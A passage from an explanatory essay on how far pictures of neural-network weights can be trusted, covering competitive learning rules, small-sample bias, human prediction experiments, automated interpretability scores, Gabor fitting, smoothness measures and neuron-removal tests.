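BCPNN divides its neurons into 30 groups of 100. Each group receives input from 8% of the pixels, selected during training, and the neurons within a group compete with one another. Every image therefore activates neurons in all 30 groups. The weights resemble prototypes of a small region instead of a whole digit. As with the k-sparse autoencoder, patterns are large when a few neurons represent the entire image and smaller when many neurons represent it together. The method with the most digit-like weights had the lowest accuracy, though all four methods were within one percentage point.

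Tambaş, Subaşı and Kabakçıoğlu (2025), in *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs*, measured how competition affects the weights. They inserted steps of Krotov and Hopfield's rule into the training of restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST, and paired each hidden neuron with the one whose weights were most similar to its own. The average cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.41 without the rule, 0.35 when the hidden neurons competed for images, and 0.37 when they applied the rule in the opposite direction, from the hidden neurons to the pixels.

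The second version also raised the accuracy of a classifier with 500 hidden neurons, from 95.8% to 96.9% with one choice of starting weights and from 93.8% to 97.0% with another. When Tambaş and colleagues shuffled the entries of the added changes, the benefit disappeared, so random disturbance alone doesn't explain it. Competition also made the neurons somewhat less alike. Measuring how alike neurons are is a useful complement to judging pictures of their weights by eye, but two neurons can have very different weights and both look like noise.

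In some competitive networks, a neuron is also influenced by pixels in ways that a picture of its input weights doesn't show. In the networks in *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (2025), all weights from the image to the neurons are excitatory, and all inhibition comes from connections between neurons. A pixel can therefore reduce a neuron's activity by exciting a competing neuron, as it can under Top-K.

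In convolutional networks, backpropagation can produce a more regular first layer than unsupervised rules do. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation and with several competitive rules. It shows images optimised to activate each neuron, which for first-layer filters should broadly resemble the weights. The paper describes the backpropagation network's first layer as more regular than the others, with clear vertical and horizontal structure and systematic colours. Krotov and Hopfield found the reverse in fully connected networks, where the weights trained with labels were the speckled ones.

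## How far judgement by eye can be trusted

Some differences between weight images are as obvious as the difference between a handwritten 3 and speckle, and no statistical test is needed to see them, but many are less clear. Most of the evidence that one network's weights are clearer than another's still comes from researchers who looked at a few dozen pictures and knew which network each one came from.

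### Which neurons a figure shows

The visual comparison of the SDMLP with the ReLU network uses nine random neurons from each. (Bricken and colleagues mention ten SDMLP neurons in the text, which is probably a slip.) Random choice prevents cherry-picking, but nine is a small sample. If a share p of a layer's neurons look like noise, the chance that nine random pictures include none of them is (1 − p)⁹, which is 5% for p = 0.28. So nine clear pictures could still come from a layer in which a quarter of the neurons are unreadable. With 25 pictures, the number that Krotov and Hopfield drew from each of their digit classifiers, the chance of missing every noisy neuron is 5% when their share is 11%.

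A small sample can also miss a few unusual but dominant neurons, such as the 13 in the SDMLP without normalisation. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, nine random pictures would include at least one of those 13 only about 11% of the time. The least interpretable neurons also matter when we compare whole networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how well people can interpret large vision models, notes that differences between models on one automated score came mainly from a tail of highly uninterpretable units.

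Choosing neurons by their activity creates a different bias, which would appear even in an untrained layer. Bricken and colleagues chose neurons this way when they showed the 125 noise-trained neurons most responsive to a photograph of a car. An untrained layer might have 10,000 neurons, each with 3,072 random weights scaled to length one. The 125 neurons with the largest weighted sums for the car photograph would each have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 to it, which is too low to see. But the average of their weight images would have a similarity of about 0.46, so it would show a faint car even though the weights were random.

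### What viewers expect to see

Bricken and colleagues labelled the SDMLP and ReLU pictures and reported no ratings by people who didn't know which was which. Such people could probably still tell the animals from the noise. Expectation matters more for finer judgements, such as whether a fuzzy spot counts as a centre-surround pattern. It also affects naming, because a viewer who knows CIFAR-10's ten classes, which include deer and horses, is likely to find one that fits a brown blob with legs.

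Asking other people to name what they see helps only if the researchers count all the answers. In a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to work out what each of two sparse autoencoder units detected by looking at five images that strongly activated it. One unit responded to bare branches and the other to water. The researchers discarded responses that were missing or very unspecific for both units, such as "I don't know". That is reasonable for collecting descriptions, but "I don't know" is one of the most informative answers in a test of whether pictures are readable.

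### Strokes that look like Gabor filters

First-layer weights can resemble receptive fields in the brain because of the data set they were trained on. Bricken and colleagues caution that Gabor-like weights learned from MNIST may only be stroke detectors. A pen stroke in MNIST is a bright bar with black on both sides, much like the middle of a Gabor filter. Photographs, by contrast, contain edges of many widths from many kinds of object.

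One could test the stroke explanation on MNIST by thickening the digits' strokes and retraining. If the neurons are stroke detectors, the bright bars in their weights should widen by about the same factor as the strokes.

### A picture of a frog and a detector of frogs

The SDMLP neuron's weights look like a frog, but the neuron may not detect frogs reliably. Suppose such a neuron is active for 500 of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and 400 of these show frogs. The training set contains 5,000 frogs, so the neuron misses 92% of them, and one in five of the photographs that activate it shows something else. The network could still recognise most frogs if other neurons cover the remaining poses and backgrounds, but then the picture shows only one of the neurons that detect frogs together.

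A weight image that looks like noise can also be useful in combination with others. Let p be a clear stripe pattern, and let n be a noise pattern orthogonal to p with five times its norm. Neurons with weights p + n and p − n each have a cosine similarity of only 0.20 to the stripes, so both look like noise. If both are active and the next layer adds their outputs, the noise cancels and the total is 2p · x, the same as the output of a striped neuron with weights 2p.

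In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for pairs of neurons that are easier to interpret together than alone, in an early layer of a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10. They added the activities of two neurons and measured how similar the images with the highest sums were to one another. Most pairs scored lower than the better of the two neurons did alone, but a good fraction scored higher. Pairing could raise scores most for the least readable neurons. Directions found by clustering the layer's activity, which combine groups of neurons, also scored higher than its single neurons.

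### Experiments with human viewers

Researchers can test whether a picture helps people predict what a unit does, instead of asking whether it looks meaningful. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a test for units inside InceptionV1, where a unit is one channel averaged over the whole image. Participants saw reference images that activated the unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by feature visualisation.

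| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of each extreme, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine of each extreme, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating image, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, people did little better than chance. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people. People did slightly better with units that researchers had picked as especially interpretable than with random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hand-picking therefore seems to be a minor problem for synthetic images from this network, though this may not hold for small samples of weight images.

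Participants' ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images seemed varied greatly and were neutral on average, even though the images clearly helped them choose. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly. So an image can be informative without seeming clear, and ratings of clarity are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on 767 units from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and they did no better on newer or larger models than on InceptionV1.

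These scores depend heavily on using extreme images. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most and least activating test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Units that were easy to predict in the original test didn't necessarily remain so. This is a reason for caution about the three photographs that most activated the frog neuron, because people can understand the images that activate a unit most without knowing how it responds to others.

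Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether more sparsely active units were easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relation. This counts against a general rule that sparse activity makes units interpretable. However, none of the models was trained to be sparse in the way the SDMLP was, and the test concerned example images for units in deeper layers. Klindt and colleagues, by contrast, report some support for the idea that interpretable features are active in smaller regions of the data.

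All these experiments used example images or feature visualisations, usually for deeper layers, and none showed people raw weight images. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the very first convolution layers, reasoning that researchers can interpret them more directly by looking at the filters. That may be true, but they did not test it.

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) found that people shown the images that most activate a unit could learn to predict which images activate it least in the first layer, but not in later layers. In InceptionV1's first layer, the least activating images look roughly like the most activating ones with the colours reversed. A weighted sum should behave this way, because reversing the contrast of a pattern reverses its contribution. The result suggests that people can understand what inhibits a first-layer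 unit as well as what excites it, although they were judging images and not weights.

How well people can judge a unit also depends on how the pictures are made. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 174 people predicted the behaviour of output units significantly better from synthetic images made with a newer method, MACO, than from those made with the standard method. The units were the same, so a low score may reflect poor pictures rather than an unreadable unit.

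### Clear pictures that mislead

Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualisations can be clear but wrong. In one network they manipulated, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. A small classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, and the circuit switches to a feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for synthetic images. Adding this circuit to every output unit of InceptionV1 lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

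In another version, Geirhos and colleagues added a unit whose filter they set to a picture of the Mona Lisa. The circuit blocks this unit's output whenever the network processes a photograph. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but the example shows that even a clear weight image can't show whether later layers use the neuron.

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified InceptionV1 responds to photographs of a class and to the visualisation of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the responses differed about as much as responses to photographs of different classes do. So even when people recognise a visualisation as a cat, most of the network doesn't process it like a photograph of a cat.

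They also proved that a unit's most and least activating images are generally not enough to predict its response to other images, even if the unit only computes a weighted sum. For example, suppose two neurons have weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and pixel values range from 0 to 1. Both neurons have their largest sum, 1, for the image (1, 1) and their smallest, 0, for (0, 0). But for the image (1, 0), the first neuron's sum is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The difference between the neurons is easy to see in their weight images, so a first-layer neuron's weights are a safer guide than optimised images, as long as the viewer can judge how a whole photograph fits them.

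### Automated scores

Human experiments are expensive, so researchers have tried to replace the participants with measures of image similarity. Klindt and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares two images by the activity they cause in a trained network. Their score for a unit is the average similarity of its five most activating images. To check the approach, they gave a simple model the same pairs of photographs that participants in the nine-model study had chosen between. For early layers of ResNet-50, its agreement with the human choices reached 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers.

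Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed a more accurate version in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. A program measures how much more each of the two test photographs resembles the strongly activating reference images than the weakly activating ones, then converts the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly. The unit's score is the average over 20 such choices. Across units, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the limit of 0.82 set by random variation in the human data. In a new test on two networks, 236 people found the 42 units with the highest scores much easier than the 42 with the lowest, as the scores had predicted.

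They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, leaving out each model's first and last layers. More accurate models tended to have lower scores. During one ResNet-50's training, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors of colour and shape, then replaces them with more useful ones that are harder to understand. How easy a unit is to understand does not necessarily show how important it is.

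In an exploratory comparison, the scores did not differ systematically between a layer's original units and those of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The scores also need controls, because units in the untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance. This was apparently because many of them responded to colour, which people can use to match images even when the network has learned nothing.

The same problem occurs in language-model research. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares two methods of reading directions in a model's weights as lists of words. Most directions scored no better than random ones, although a minority scored much higher. One method also scored higher than the other on random matrices, so comparing their scores directly would have greatly exaggerated its advantage. Similarly, non-negative weights and a favourable display might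 make even an untrained network's pictures easier to read. Any comparison of the SDMLP with a ReLU network therefore needs an untrained version of each, with the same constraints and display.

Newer scores measure more than similarity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clear the common theme of a unit's example images is and whether the images have several unrelated themes, and tests them in user studies. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in the evaluation data for text-based explanations that could inflate automated scores.

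### A blind test for weight images

The prediction test would also work for raw weight images. Participants would see one neuron's weights and two photographs, and choose the photograph that gives the larger weighted sum. The weight images from all the networks, trained and untrained, would appear in random order, on the same scale and without labels. Calculating the sums always gives the correct answer, so any errors would show what participants miss when they judge a weight image by eye.

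The test also needs a condition without the weight image. If all of a neuron's weights are positive and the photographs differ in brightness, the brighter photograph usually gives the larger sum. People could then do well by always choosing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

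A stricter version would show another neuron's weight image instead of no image, which would also reveal whether people pay attention to the pattern.

If the question is only whether the weights look like something, several people can label the same pictures independently. The survey recommends measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

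Suppose two people each call 80% of the pictures "readable" and agree on 70% of them. If they answered independently, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so their agreement is barely better than chance, and κ is only 0.06. High agreement would show that people see the same thing in the weights, but not that what they see predicts what the neuron does.

### Fitting Gabor functions

A computer can replace the judgement that a weight image "looks like a Gabor filter" by finding the Gabor function closest to the weights:

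g = A exp(−x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ²) cos(2πf x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are a pixel's distances from the centre of the pattern, across and along the stripes. A is the strength of the pattern, σₓ and σᵧ are its width and length, f is the number of stripe cycles per pixel, and φ is the phase. With the orientation and the two coordinates of the centre, there are eight numbers to adjust. The share of the weights that the fit explains is 1 − |w − g|²/|w|².

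The fit tests whether the weights have a particular form. Weights that clearly look like a frog would fit poorly, while a stroke detector trained on MNIST could fit very well. Small filters are also too easy to fit. Eight adjustable numbers would explain roughly 16% or more of pure noise in a 7 × 7 filter with one colour channel, and nearly all of it in a 3 × 3 filter, which has only nine weights. Fitting untrained filters of the same size shows how much of the result comes from this flexibility.

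A pattern can fit a Gabor function well and still differ from the receptive fields found in the brain. In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Ringach (2002) found that Gabor functions describe the receptive fields of simple cells in monkeys well. He then compared the cells with the patterns predicted by sparse coding and independent component analysis. Although these patterns look convincingly biological to the eye, they had more stripes than the cells' receptive fields, and neither method produced the broad fields with little preference for orientation that are common in monkeys.

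A poor fit doesn't always matter for the neuron's behaviour. Suppose a neuron's weights are the sum of a coarse Gabor pattern and fine speckle of equal length. The Gabor fit explains only half of the weights. But if the coarse pattern's strength in photographs is 1 and the speckle's is 0.01, as in the earlier examples, the Gabor pattern accounts for 99.99% of the variance of the neuron's sum. It therefore helps to compare the sums that the real and fitted weights produce on photographs, to test whether the simple description predicts what drives the neuron.

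### Measuring smoothness

Smoothness separates learned structure from random speckle without assuming a particular pattern. It can be measured by the correlation between neighbouring weights. A 28 × 28 weight image has 1,512 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, so independent random weights usually give a correlation within about 0.05 of zero. A neuron with a correlation of 0.2 clearly has some structure, although its picture would look like noise to most people.

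A smooth picture may still be unreadable, like the soft clouds produced by adding photographs with random signs. Smoothness helps people recognise a pattern, but measuring it does not show whether they can recognise one, and it gives no information about the neuron's role in the network.

The meaning of a high smoothness value depends on the control it is compared with. An untrained network shows how smooth the starting weights were. Shuffling a trained neuron's weights among the pixels changes their arrangement but not their sizes, so it shows whether the arrangement matters. A network trained on the same photographs with random labels shows how much smoothness the images produce on their own. If its weights are as smooth as the real classifier's, the smoothness is not evidence that the neuron has learned anything about the classes.

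### Comparing weights with activity

A weight image should resemble the images that activate the neuron most, and we can measure this resemblance with cosine similarity instead of judging it by eye. This tests whether the weight image predicts the neuron's behaviour. However, the result is partly circular, as it was for the frog neuron's three photographs, and even an untrained neuron shows some agreement. A better test uses photographs that activate the neuron to many different degrees, including some that don't activate it at all. Disagreement doesn't prove that the weights are misleading either, since a neuron's weights and its activation pattern can differ.

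Class selectivity measures how closely a neuron's activity is linked to particular classes. It is a useful check on judgement by eye because it doesn't depend on the weight image. The imaginary frog neuron, active for 400 frogs and 100 photographs spread evenly over the other nine classes, has a class entropy of 0.94. That is low even though the neuron misses most frogs, so a second measure is needed for the fraction of the class that activates the neuron. A neuron can also be selective for the wrong reason, for example if it responds to green backgrounds that are common in frog photographs. A clean edge detector is likely to be active for every class, so a neuron with poor selectivity can still have a readable weight image.

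### Removing the neuron

To find out whether a neuron matters for the classification, we can set its output to zero and measure how the class scores or the accuracy change. Looking at strongly activating images can't replace this test. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that even a visually coherent set of images may not establish that a feature influences the model's later behaviour. Borowski and colleagues cite a 2018 suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that readable units may even matter less than others.

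A removal test can miss an important neuron if others have the same effect. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the score for "frog", which is 1.5 higher than the score for "deer". Removing either one leaves frog ahead by 0.5, so the network's answer doesn't change, but removing both puts deer ahead by 0.5. If we removed them one at a time and looked only at accuracy, both neurons would appear useless, although the drop in the frog score would show their effect.

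Setting the output to zero can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. If a neuron outputs about 0.5 for every image, later layers may rely on that constant even though it carries no information about the image. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and removes only the variation between images.

Top-K complicates removal further, because another neuron becomes active in place of the one removed. In the earlier example, the five neurons A to E have sums of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.4. With k = 2 and the next-largest value subtracted, A outputs 0.5 and C outputs 0.3. If we remove C before the competition, E becomes active with an output of 0.2, and A's output rises to 0.7 because the value subtracted is now B's 0.2. The change in the class scores then combines the effects of three neurons. Setting C's output to zero after the competition isolates C's contribution, while removing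 C beforehand shows how well the rest of the network can replace it.
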